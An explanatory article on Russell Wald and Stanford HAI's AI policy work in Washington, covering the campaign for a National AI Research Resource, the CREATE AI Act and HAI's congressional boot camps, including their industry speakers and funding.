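# Russell Wald and Stanford HAI's policy work in Washington

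## Who Russell Wald is and how Stanford HAI came to work on policy

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds AI research across Stanford University, teaches executives and officials, and publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. It also tries to influence US government policy on AI. Its staff and professors write papers for officials, teach congressional aides and testify before committees, and they have campaigned for years for a public computing service for academic researchers. Russell Wald joined HAI in 2020 as its first director of policy, built its policy program, and is now the institute's executive director.

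Wald is an administrator, not a professor or a computer scientist. He has a degree in political science and global studies from UCLA, according to his official Stanford HAI profile, *Russell Wald*. Before 2020, he worked on government relations and national security programs elsewhere at Stanford. HAI already had scientists and hired him to deal with governments.

### The institute and its directors

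Four Stanford professors founded HAI in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Fei-Fei Li had helped create ImageNet, the labeled image database that many people credit with setting off modern deep learning. John Etchemendy, a philosopher, had been the university's provost, its chief academic officer. Christopher Manning and James Landay are computer scientists; Manning works on language and Landay on how people use computers. In a 2026 interview, Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Landay recalled that the founders had bet AI would be consequential enough to "reverberate across society", so they wanted all seven of Stanford's schools involved. A policy program follows fairly naturally from that bet, because if AI is going to affect hospitals, courts and jobs, HAI's audience includes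 the people who write the rules for them.

HAI's leadership titles have changed several times, and its older web pages are still online, so published lists of its leaders can contradict each other. In the 2021–22 academic year, Li and Etchemendy were the two "Denning Co-Directors" and Landay was vice director. ("Denning" is part of the post's formal name and does not indicate rank.) A later page, Stanford HAI's *Leadership*, lists Li as on leave and Landay as acting co-director. By the 2024–25 annual report (Stanford HAI, 2025), HAI had three full co-directors, all of whom signed the report's opening letter with Wald.

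In early 2026 the three posts became one. Landay is listed as co-director in a January 23 news item on his profile, Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, and as director in an April 2 item, so the change came between those dates. On May 4, Stanford HAI announced a merger with Stanford Data Science, a separate initiative that ran the university's Marlowe computing cluster. The combined institute kept the HAI name, with Landay "continuing" as Denning Director. Li keeps the title of founding director, co-chairs the advisory council with former Stanford president John Hennessy, and advises the current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI for the whole university. Etchemendy stays on as a senior fellow and advisor. In November 2026, the institute's main policy page, Stanford HAI's *Policy*, still had old photographs with old captions identifying Li and Etchemendy as co-directors.

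The merger left the policy program in place but slightly changed how the institute describes its work. HAI used to list research, education and policy. The merged institute has three "pillars": discovery, education and AI's impact on society, which presumably includes policy.

### Wald's career

Wald's published biographies agree on the order of his jobs but are vague about several of the dates. The fullest account of his early career is a Stanford Law School page from his time as HAI's director of policy. He worked for the Los Angeles World Affairs Council before coming to Stanford, where he was special assistant to Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, and to Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense. He then managed national security programs at the headquarters of the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center on the Stanford campus. One of these was the Stanford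 Congressional Cyber Boot Camp, a forerunner of the AI course he later set up at HAI. In 2015 he ran the program for Carter's visit to Stanford as secretary.

From 2016 to 2020, Wald led government relations for Hoover, covering national security, cyber and technology policy. He also joined its Washington office. No biography lists a government affairs job for him before 2016 or gives the year he arrived at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* reported in January 2025 that he had been at the university for over a decade, so he was there by January 2015.

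Wald was most likely HAI's director of policy from 2020, its managing director by the end of 2022, and its deputy director from November 2023. According to Milken Institute's *Russell Wald*, a speaker's biography that Wald supplied, he was "from 2020 - 2022" HAI's first director of policy and later its managing director for policy and society. This could be read as meaning that both jobs ended in 2022, but Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists him as managing director, and Stanford HAI (2023) described that as the role he was leaving when it named him deputy director on November 7, 2023. The previous deputy director, Michael Sellitto, had left in June 2022 for the AI company Anthropic.

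As deputy director, Wald took charge of research, education, corporate programs and administration as well as policy. No announcement gives the date of his promotion to executive director, but Stanford HAI was using that title for him by November 22, 2024. Singapore FinTech Festival's *Russell Wald*, a speaker's biography, has the most complete list of what he now oversees: research, education, finance and administration, communications, industry programs, and the "policy and society hub". Policy has therefore been one of several departments under him for about three years. Someone else manages the policy staff, but he still writes policy papers, talks to reporters about AI legislation, and sits on the steering committee of the AI Index.

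### Who does the policy work, and where

Elena Cryst is HAI's Director of Policy and Society, according to Stanford HAI's *Elena Cryst*. "Policy and Society" is HAI's own name for the program, which outsiders sometimes describe as its "policy arm". Daniel Zhang, now the institute's chief of staff, used to lead its policy research, outreach and teaching, according to Stanford HAI's *Daniel Zhang*, and before that he managed the AI Index. He still co-writes policy briefs. Caroline Meinhardt is senior policy research manager. The publications listed on her profile, Stanford HAI's *Caroline Meinhardt*, cover topics ranging from Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to the regulation of medical chatbots.

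The permanent policy staff seems small, and professors do much of the substantive work. Daniel Ho, a law professor who runs a Stanford laboratory on regulation and government, has probably done more of it than anyone. In the 2024–25 academic year, Stanford HAI counted nine policy briefs, two issue briefs, two white papers and four replies to federal requests for comment, with more than 70 faculty members and scholars taking part. Three years earlier, it had counted five policy briefs and three replies to the White House science office.

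This arrangement makes it hard to tell who is speaking. In 2023, Stanford HAI credited Ho with hours of testimony to Congress "on HAI's behalf". But when the institute lists a reply to a federal agency on its website, it usually writes that "Stanford scholars respond" and names them. One such reply, from March 2025, went to the government under the names of Stanford CRFM, Stanford RegLab and Stanford HAI (2025) and opens with "We recommend". The website lists seven authors for it, including Wald. Readers who want to know HAI's position as an institute have to check who signed each document.

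HAI is based in California and lists no Washington office. During 2021–22 it moved into the ground floor of the Gates Computer Science Building on the Stanford campus. HAI reported that its policy team took professors to Washington that year to brief the White House science office, the State Department, the National Security Council, the CIA, the National Science Foundation, several congressional committees, the offices of six senators and four representatives, and four think tanks. Members of Congress and foreign delegations also visit the campus.

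HAI's closest thing to a regular presence in Washington is a summer fellowship for students. The 2024–25 program placed eight students in Senate offices and in think tanks of different political leanings, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution. One student drafted bills for Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The students worked for their hosts rather than as HAI's Washington staff, but the institute gains people who know how a Senate office runs.

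It has also brought in people from both parties. On the same day in April 2024, HAI appointed as visiting fellows Susan Rice, President Biden's former domestic policy advisor, and Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in the first Trump administration (Stanford HAI, 2024). Kratsios returned to government in 2025 as head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and to which HAI's scholars regularly write.

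### The tools of a policy program

A university program like this has five main ways to influence a government.

HAI's first policy tool is the research paper, usually condensed into a policy brief of a few pages that states a finding and makes a recommendation. HAI also writes "explainers" that summarize a law without arguing for or against it. Its second tool is teaching, which ranges from a boot camp for congressional staff to free online courses for civil servants. HAI can use both tools without a request from an official.

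When a congressional committee invites an expert to testify, the expert submits a written statement and then answers members' questions on the record. In a request for information, a federal agency announces that it is about to set a policy, lists its questions and a deadline, and takes replies from anyone. Large companies and professors reply through the same process, and the agency does not have to follow their advice.

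In everyday speech, lobbying covers all of the above, but the legal definition is much narrower. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organizations that spend more than a set amount on lobbying must register and file regular reports. The act covers, roughly, contact with lawmakers or senior officials on behalf of a client or employer about particular bills, rules or programs. It excludes testimony before a committee, replies to published requests for comment, and anything a person says through the press. A university institute can therefore do a great deal to get a bill passed without making any lobbying contacts in the legal sense.

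HAI has done some of this openly. In its report on 2021–22, Stanford HAI described two public events on the National AI Research Resource, the public computing service it wanted, as an effort to "better educate policymakers and combat false narratives". In November 2024, Wald told the news site Semafor that it was important to pass the bill that would establish the service in law. The events and Wald's comments could fairly be called advocacy, but neither is lobbying under the statute.

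The advocates also ask for different kinds of action. When Congress *authorizes* a program, it passes a law that creates the program, says what it is for and which agency runs it, and often names a sum that Congress may later spend on it. The money comes only when Congress *appropriates* it, normally in a yearly spending law that different committees write. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large increases for the National Science Foundation, but later spending laws provided far less. An agency may also start something small with money it already has, without a law that mentions the program by name.

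Advocates for a federal program can win the vote to authorize it and still get no money, which matters when judging any such campaign. HAI's list of Washington briefings for 2021–22 includes the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, which handle authorizing bills on science, but not the appropriations committee of either chamber.

A statute and an executive order differ in a similar way. Both houses of Congress must pass a statute, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. It then stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A president can issue an executive order alone, directing federal agencies on how to use powers and money they already have. That means an order can act quickly, but it cannot appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and President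 Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An executive order is therefore an unreliable basis for a program that needs to buy computers and pay staff over many years.

### What Wald thinks universities are for

Wald believes that universities must stay in AI research so that governments can learn from someone other than companies, and that universities are falling behind. He made this case to Stanford students in a January 2025 talk. According to The Stanford Daily, he said that around 70% of doctoral candidates in AI go into industry and 20% into academia, that companies also attract most of the money, and that research has become less transparent. He wanted the government to keep investing in public sector AI and said that academia itself needed reform.

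The written version of this argument is *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a brief whose co-authors include Wald, Li and Cryst. The brief states that no university can build a frontier AI system on a par with industry's, and that industry has more than a thousand times as much compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. It recommends that universities concentrate on training the next generation of researchers and on science in the public interest, and that governments pay for this work.

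Wald and seven others signed a December 2025 reply to OSTP that called for federal support for "team science". Landay has since described this as groups of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and data scientists, instead of the usual five-person laboratory.

Wald also sees a more modest job for universities in explaining AI. In April 2026 he told Politico that many officials need to better understand "world models", AI systems that predict what will happen in a physical environment.

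The compute gap is real, and hardly anyone disputes it. The case for closing it with public money is weaker, because it depends on academics using the computers for things companies would not do anyway, such as publishing openly or working on problems with no market. That is plausible, and the history of the field supports it, since university researchers invented much of the technology that companies now sell. But Wald runs a university institute and is asking the government to fund university research, so an official would be right to want examples from him.

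## The campaign for public AI computing, 2019 to 2026

HAI's longest campaign has been for a public service that gives university researchers computing power and government data. Li and Etchemendy, then HAI's co-directors, first called for one in 2019. They set out their case the following March in a post on the institute's website, *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They wrote that advanced AI research needs computing power and large datasets, and that academics lacked both. Google had used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena, far more than a university group could spend on one project. Most large datasets belonged to companies or the government.

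Their remedy was a "National Research Cloud" that would offer academics affordable time on powerful computers and access to government data in a secure environment. Researchers might use Medicare and veterans' health records to find ways to improve care, for example, or weather data to forecast crop yields. Li and Etchemendy asked only for a task force from academia, government and industry to plan the service. Congress could agree to that much more easily than to their 2019 proposal, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, that the federal government spend $12 billion a year on AI for a decade.

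### The letter and the law

Sources disagree about whether and when the letter meant to accompany the proposal was released. In 2019, HAI organized the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the president and Congress. Li and Etchemendy wrote in a March 2020 post that they had decided to hold it back because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. Three months later, VentureBeat reported that the universities had sent the letter in 2019, and HAI's October 2021 white paper says the institute published it in March 2020. The post is the best evidence because the organizers wrote it at the time. The white paper probably confuses the letter with the post. Either way, HAI could tell Congress that 22 leading universities supported the idea.

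Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in June 2020, together with a bipartisan group in the House. More than 20 organizations soon backed the idea, including Stanford and Ohio State, the nonprofits Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired a national commission on AI and security, also supported it.

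Congress put the act into its annual defense bill, which it passed in December 2020 and enacted over President Trump's veto in January 2021. The act called the planned service the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, and that name gradually replaced HAI's.

In Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Wald called the law "our success". By then he, Daniel Ho and the privacy researcher Jennifer King were teaching a Stanford Law School course in which students worked out how to design the service. Wald said he wanted to give the task force a report that would make its job "significantly easier". In June 2021 the government named the task force's members, including Li.

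### The white paper and what the government built

The course produced a long white paper, which HAI had commissioned. Ho, King, Wald and Christopher Wan, a Stanford law and business student, wrote it. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) gave a fuller account of how academics were falling behind. It used a list of 15 well-known AI breakthroughs between 2012 and 2018 that OpenAI had analyzed. Companies were responsible for eleven, including all eight from 2015 onward. OpenAI had meant its analysis to show the importance of computing power, so the list probably favors work that only companies could afford. Ho and colleagues accepted that academics were still making important contributions where less compute was needed.

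Most of the paper is about design, and the biggest decision was whether to buy time from commercial cloud companies or build public machines. Ho and colleagues wanted the government to start on both, by expanding CloudBank, a small National Science Foundation (NSF) program, to pay for researchers' use of commercial clouds immediately while it piloted publicly owned computers. Buying time is quick and researchers already know the software, but owning machines is much cheaper if they are busy nearly all the time. At Purdue University, five years on the university's own cluster cost a little over a third as much as the same work on Amazon's cloud, and less than a fifth as much as on Google's. A Virginia Tech study put the five-year cost at $15.5 million for the university's own machines and $136.3 million for reserved time on Amazon's cloud.

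NSF's pilot of the NAIRR, which opened in January 2024, cost the government less than either option because it used public machines that already existed and commercial computing time that was largely donated. The public machines were six national supercomputers, two of them at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC, 2024). According to NSF, one company, Voltage Park, donated a million hours on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Researchers therefore got a mixture of public and commercial computing, much as the white paper had proposed.

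Ho and colleagues wanted to open the service first to faculty members in any field who are eligible to lead research projects. Students would get access through them. Every eligible researcher would automatically receive a basic amount of compute, and anyone who needed more would apply for it, so the service would not have to review every small request. Ho and colleagues left companies out of the plan. The United States has over 31 million small businesses, and they doubted that the service could decide which of them counted as researchers.

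The pilot also concentrates on researchers and educators, but it works project by project and on a much smaller scale. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The white paper's figures imply that the country had more than 140,000 full-time faculty doing research in 2013. The comparison is rough because a team can include several professors, but the pilot clearly serves a small fraction of the people the white paper's proposal was meant to serve.

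Data mattered as much as compute in the original proposal. Ho and colleagues recommended tiered access, in which all users could work with government data that was already public but would have to apply for more sensitive data for each project. The service would start with low-risk data such as satellite images and add tax and veterans' records much later, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies may do with personal records.

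This half of the plan has moved more slowly. NSF has selected ten datasets for the pilot and invited demonstration projects that include secure environments for sensitive data. These first steps fall far short of the linked health records that Li and Etchemendy described in 2020.

Ho and colleagues recommended first housing the service in a federally funded research and development center, an organization that a contractor runs for a federal agency, such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Being attached to an agency would make it easier to get that agency's data. Later the service would become a public-private partnership, with government officials, academics and technology companies governing it together.

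NSF kept control of the pilot instead, with help from other agencies. It calls the NAIRR a public-private partnership, but the companies have a smaller role than they had in the white paper. Under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), federal agencies sit on the steering committee, while private partners contribute resources and give feedback through their own forum.

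The task force published an interim report in 2022 and asked for comments, which gave HAI one more chance to shape the design before the task force finished. Ho, King and colleagues (2022) replied "on behalf of" HAI in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*, so the response was closer to an institutional position than the white paper, which gave only its authors' views. They were pleased that a large majority of the task force's recommendations "aligned very closely" with their own. Their main objection was to giving access to companies with federal research grants, and they wanted to restrict the service to universities for the first three years.

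### Who stood to gain

The white paper discloses that Stanford had lobbied for the task force act, and that Wald had built a coalition of academics, companies and civil society groups and "lobbied Congress" to pass it. Stanford did not describe much of HAI's other advocacy as lobbying. The paper also discloses that Li had been an early supporter of the task force, had lectured to the class, and now sat on the task force itself. Given these ties, the interim report's resemblance to the white paper is not very surprising.

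HAI was also taking money and free cloud computing from AI21 Labs, Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft sell cloud services, and the paper's first practical recommendation was for the government to buy more of them. Ho's laboratory had received computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. King had received research gifts from Mozilla, Facebook and Accenture in a previous job.

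HAI's answer is its fundraising policy, quoted in the paper, under which donors "cannot dictate research topics pursued by HAI researchers" or control whether results are published. Ho and colleagues added that no donor or company was involved in researching or producing the paper, although they had asked many people for comments. A feedback session in August 2021 included people from IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as from AI Now and Data & Society, two research groups often critical of the technology industry. Michael Kratsios, who now heads OSTP and was then at Scale AI, also attended.

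The policy stops donors from giving orders, but it is less useful when an institute and its donors want the same thing, as they did here. Still, a paper meant to please Amazon would hardly have included figures showing that the company's cloud could cost nearly nine times as much as a university's own machines. Stanford also had less to gain than most universities. HAI's own article about the course listed Stanford with Google and Microsoft among the institutions that could already afford this kind of research.

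A more serious objection is that the plan could strengthen the companies it was supposed to balance. If the government needs Amazon, Google or Microsoft to launch a research cloud, public money meant to reduce academics' dependence on those companies goes to the companies. Ho and colleagues raised this objection themselves and said it was one reason they took publicly owned machines seriously. They also wrote that the service would give more people access to AI research but "would not categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power" in the industry. It would help academics audit large models for bias, but no company would have to submit to an audit. They said antitrust and the certification of algorithms needed separate policies.

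The objection has been only partly right so far. The companies have mostly donated computing to the pilot rather than sold it, so the NAIRR has not become the large new source of federal sales that critics might have feared. But the donors presumably benefit when young researchers learn on their products, and researchers who depend on gifts can lose access when a donor's priorities change. Publicly owned machines would prevent that loss of access, but they are the expensive part of the plan.

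### The $2.6 billion plan and the CREATE AI Act

The task force published its final plan, which would cost $2.6 billion over six years, in early 2023. That February, Wald and King wrote in Semafor that Congress should pass a law and appropriate the full amount. They called the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier "Big Tech's AI moment" and said universities could not match it with the computers they had. They compared the proposed investment to particle accelerators, which governments pay for because no single laboratory can.

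Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act that July to establish the NAIRR in law. Wald responded in August with an article on HAI's website, "We Must Pass the Create AI Act", which the institute's campaign page, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*, still lists. He signed the article, but HAI published and promoted it, so his view was close to the institute's.

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told NSF to start a pilot, and the agency opened it in January 2024 as a two-year trial while the legislation was still pending. That May, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, estimated that the agency could keep the pilot projects going for "a year, maybe more" and said it needed more money to maintain the effort. The Senate commerce committee approved the CREATE AI Act on July 31, and the House science committee followed in September, Axios reported. The bill died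 when the Congress ended without a floor vote in either chamber.

NSF kept the pilot running after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill that spring. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*, the pilot had by then supported more than 340 projects. Obernolte also promoted the bill as a way to help startups and small businesses, which HAI had at first wanted to exclude from the resource.

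The same four senators reintroduced the Senate version in 2026: Democrats Heinrich and Cory Booker, and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* shows how broad the argument for it had become. Young talked about competition with China, while Booker wanted to stop a few large companies from shaping all AI research, a concern closer to what Li and Etchemendy had written six years earlier.

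On June 25, 2026, the House science committee approved the bill 29–0. Obernolte told the committee that, as computing needs grew, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He has also included the NAIRR in a much broader draft AI bill, which gives it a second route through Congress but ties it to more controversial proposals.

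HAI is less visible at this stage than it was in 2020. The House Science Committee's page for the bill, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists three endorsers: the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the nonprofit SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. The bill now has its own supporters outside Stanford, though HAI's absence from the list does not mean that Stanford has lost interest.

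### What the operations center pays for

While Congress debated the bill, NSF went ahead with the NAIRR under its existing powers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation for the NAIRR. NSF invited proposals for an operations center that September, and on September 1, 2026 it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work.

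The task force's plan comes to about $433 million a year for an entire national service, including the computing. The center's award is $7 million a year and pays for coordination, so it does not show how much of the recommended amount the government is spending. The center's staff will train users, bring datasets and software together, deal with the agencies and companies that supply the machines, and run a single website where researchers can find and request resources. NSF specified that the center would not receive money to buy or operate the computers that researchers use, or to run competitions that choose which resources to fund.

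The money for computers is in other budgets and is difficult to add up. NSF already pays for several supercomputers and is backing a large new computing facility in Texas. Dan Stanzione, the Texas center's director, expects NAIRR users to need it. In 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million program of state and regional hubs to widen access to compute and data. The companies' donations also have value but don't require an appropriation. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, includes the pilot in a $655 million total for all its AI work and gives no separate figure for the NAIRR. Total public spending on the service is certainly more than $7 million a year but very unlikely to be near $433 million, because NSF's AI total also has to cover research grants, education and much else.

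The center's funding is also less secure than a five-year award suggests. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money comes from the agency's regular annual appropriations. NSF will review the center's performance after two years, and continued payments depend on the agency's priorities and available funds. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54.7%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Congress can reject the request, but if NSF lost half its budget, it would have to reconsider every program not required by law.

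The best remaining argument for the CREATE AI Act is that NSF could no longer close the NAIRR simply by changing its priorities, though the bill would not guarantee any money. Its prospects this year are poor. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, and by early December there had been no reports of a floor vote on the bill in either chamber. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it in a third Congress.

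## Teaching Congress through boot camps, briefs and testimony

Amy Zegart, Wald and the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin founded Stanford's first boot camp for congressional staff in 2014, five years before HAI existed, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a booklet for participants. It began as a course on cybersecurity, and by 2019 the Hoover Institution was running one on "Cyber & AI". HAI held the first boot camp devoted to AI alone on August 8–10, 2022, and now holds it every year.

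HAI has also given 2019 as the year its program started. Stanford HAI (2023) counted 76 participants by then, which is about right if the total includes 24 people from the 2019 Hoover course. HAI was probably counting that course as its own.

### How the boot camp works

The course lasts three days and is open to mid-level and senior staff from both chambers. Congressional fellows, who work on Capitol Hill temporarily, cannot apply, and nobody can attend online. According to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), participants get a Stanford certificate.

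Demand rose after the release of ChatGPT. Hundreds of people applied for 28 places in 2023, 40% more than the year before, according to a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku quoted in the lobbying newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was planning a series of AI forums for that fall, according to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023), so congressional offices had a good reason to learn quickly.

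HAI pays for flights from Washington, a hotel near campus, meals and local transport. In 2024 it spent about $1,618 on one House member's aide, including $735 for three hotel nights, according to Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024), which Wald signed. The 2022 trip cost $51,349 for 24 people, according to *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*, a page from LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff.

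House rules allow this kind of gift, but the House Committee on Ethics must approve each employee's trip in advance, and the employee must file a disclosure within 15 days of returning. The sponsor must also explain why it invited each person. Stanford University (2025) wrote that every House invitee had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence".

The rules are much looser for universities than for companies. An ordinary sponsor that employs registered lobbyists may pay only for attendance at a one-day event, with one night's lodging, or two if it can justify the second, but universities are exempt. A technology company with lobbyists therefore could not pay for a three-day boot camp like Stanford's, but it can send someone to speak at one.

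### What the staff learn

The 2026 program had 15 sessions over three days, plus two laboratory visits and three evening events. The full agenda is in Stanford HAI's booklet for the August 10–12 course, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Monday's sessions covered the basics. Landay gave the first, on designing AI around the people it affects. Jennifer King and the biomedical data scientist James Zou then covered data, including how developers obtain it and how bias gets into it. Two engineers, Azalia Mirhoseini and H.-S. Philip Wong, explained chips, their energy use and their importance in international competition. The next session was on safety in systems such as driverless cars and aircraft, where developers must decide how much risk is acceptable. Three scholars then compared ways of governing AI, from laws that restrict model development to government institutes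 that test models. Over dinner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson discussed automation and jobs.

Tuesday's sessions were about AI in specific industries and areas of government. The health care panel covered better diagnosis and the unsettled question of who is liable when something goes wrong. Staff would then visit Stanford's robotics center before sessions on robotics, AI in schools and, with Daniel Ho, AI in federal agencies. A business panel came next. At the keynote dinner, Wald would moderate a conversation among Li, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

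Wednesday started at SLAC, a national accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs for the government. The remaining sessions covered scientific discovery, electricity for AI, national security, changes to the law, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The course ended with a conversation between the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the former Stanford president John Hennessy.

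Earlier boot camps also had a three-hour exercise in which staff played members of the National Security Council. In 2023 and 2024 they had to respond to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which the United States might deploy AI. The 2026 agenda has a 90-minute panel on national security instead. This seems a loss, because the exercise was the only part of the course in which staff had to make decisions themselves.

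The keynote dinners have changed too. From 2022 to 2024 their theme was AI and democracy, including a lot about disinformation and authoritarian governments. The theme was "open innovation" and global competition in 2025, and "U.S.-led innovation" in 2026. Company executives also joined the dinner panel in those two years. These changes roughly follow the shift in Washington's priorities under Trump, and HAI may simply be covering what staffers' bosses are asking about. But an aide who attended only in 2026 would have come away with a different idea of which AI problems matter most than one who attended in 2022.

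HAI also teaches other officials, and in 2024 it co-hosted an AI boot camp for the state of California. Its competitors include Johns Hopkins and Princeton. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) described their sessions, including one in Washington for about 50 congressional staffers.

### Who attends

Boot camp participants have been close to evenly split between the parties every year. For the first three years, LegiStorm counted participants from their travel disclosures. The 2025 figures come from the list in Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), which covers only House staff, so total attendance was presumably higher. The 2026 figures count the people whose biographies HAI printed before the event.

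| Year | Staff | Republican | Democratic | Party not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2025 (House only) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 (expected) | 24 | 10 | 11 | 3 |

HAI's own figures differ slightly. It reported 25 participants in 2022 and 28 in 2023.

Many of these people work for influential members. The 2024 group included aides to House Speaker Mike Johnson and to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The 2026 list includes the aides who handle AI for Jay Obernolte, the main House sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, and for Senator Mike Rounds, a sponsor of the Senate version. It also includes one person from each chamber's appropriations committee. Neither committee was on HAI's list of Washington briefings for 2021–22.

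### Industry's place on the program

The most common criticism of events like this is that they let companies help teach the people who will regulate them. The boot camp has included industry speakers from the start. In 2023, they included James Manyika of Google, Meta's chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to the syllabus that Stanford HAI (2023) filed with the House. In 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at the keynote dinner. The business panel that year included Google's head of AI policy and Matt Perault, who has the same job at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

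These speakers have a lot at stake in Congress. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reported the next month that Andreessen Horowitz was among the backers of a $100 million political fund meant to prevent stricter AI regulation. Perault was due back on the panel in 2026. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that senators from both parties questioned Huang about the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China in December 2026, less than four months after the dinner with him. The boot camp's 2026 list included a senior counsel to the House committee on competition with China.

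Moore complains that watchdog groups are usually missing from the agendas of sponsored trips, which is only partly true of Stanford's. The 2026 session on governance included Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable and has a fellowship at a civil rights organization. But she shared an hour with two other speakers and a moderator, while Huang was one of the week's main attractions.

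An exchange from 2023 shows how the format can help a company. A legislative director for a House Republican asked the business panel what AI companies should do about misinformation before the 2024 election. Clark suggested that the FBI or intelligence agencies brief companies on election manipulation so they would know what to look for. The idea was reasonable, but it described what the government could do for companies when the question was about what companies owed the public. *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*, a rewritten version of Tiku's report, describes the exchange. It also says that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, was concerned that civil society groups have fewer resources to get their views across. He thought that understanding AI's dangers required hearing from the people it harms.

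Counting only the company speakers understates industry's presence, because several Stanford speakers also have company roles. Wong, who taught staff about chips, is also chief scientist of the chipmaker TSMC in an advisory capacity. Hennessy chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Rice is on the board of the AI company C3.ai. HAI printed these roles in the 2026 booklet, where staff could find them, but the 2025 syllabus listed Wong only as a Stanford professor.

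The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, made a broader version of this criticism in its May 2024 report *Working the Refs*, which said that 15 of the 22 academics at a congressional roundtable on AI had ties to large technology companies. Li, Brynjolfsson and the political theorist Rob Reich were among them, and all three have spoken at the boot camp. The group defined ties very loosely. It counted a director of the AI Now Institute because the institute had started with corporate money, even though it later stopped taking such money and became a prominent critic of the industry. Reich responded by citing HAI's fundraising policy.

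Wald answered in 2023 that HAI wanted to inform staff and did not want to steer their laws. He also said that his policy division took no corporate money, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of press coverage. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, paid most of the cost that year.

The 2022 boot camp gives Wald's answer some support, because it included sessions that a company designing a course to suit itself would probably have left out. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), King told staff that companies scrape people's data without consent or payment. She suggested limits on data collection across society and raised the possibility of taxing data as an asset. The computer scientist Percy Liang said that competition was making the big AI companies more secretive, and compared their control of the best models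 to private ownership of all the roads.

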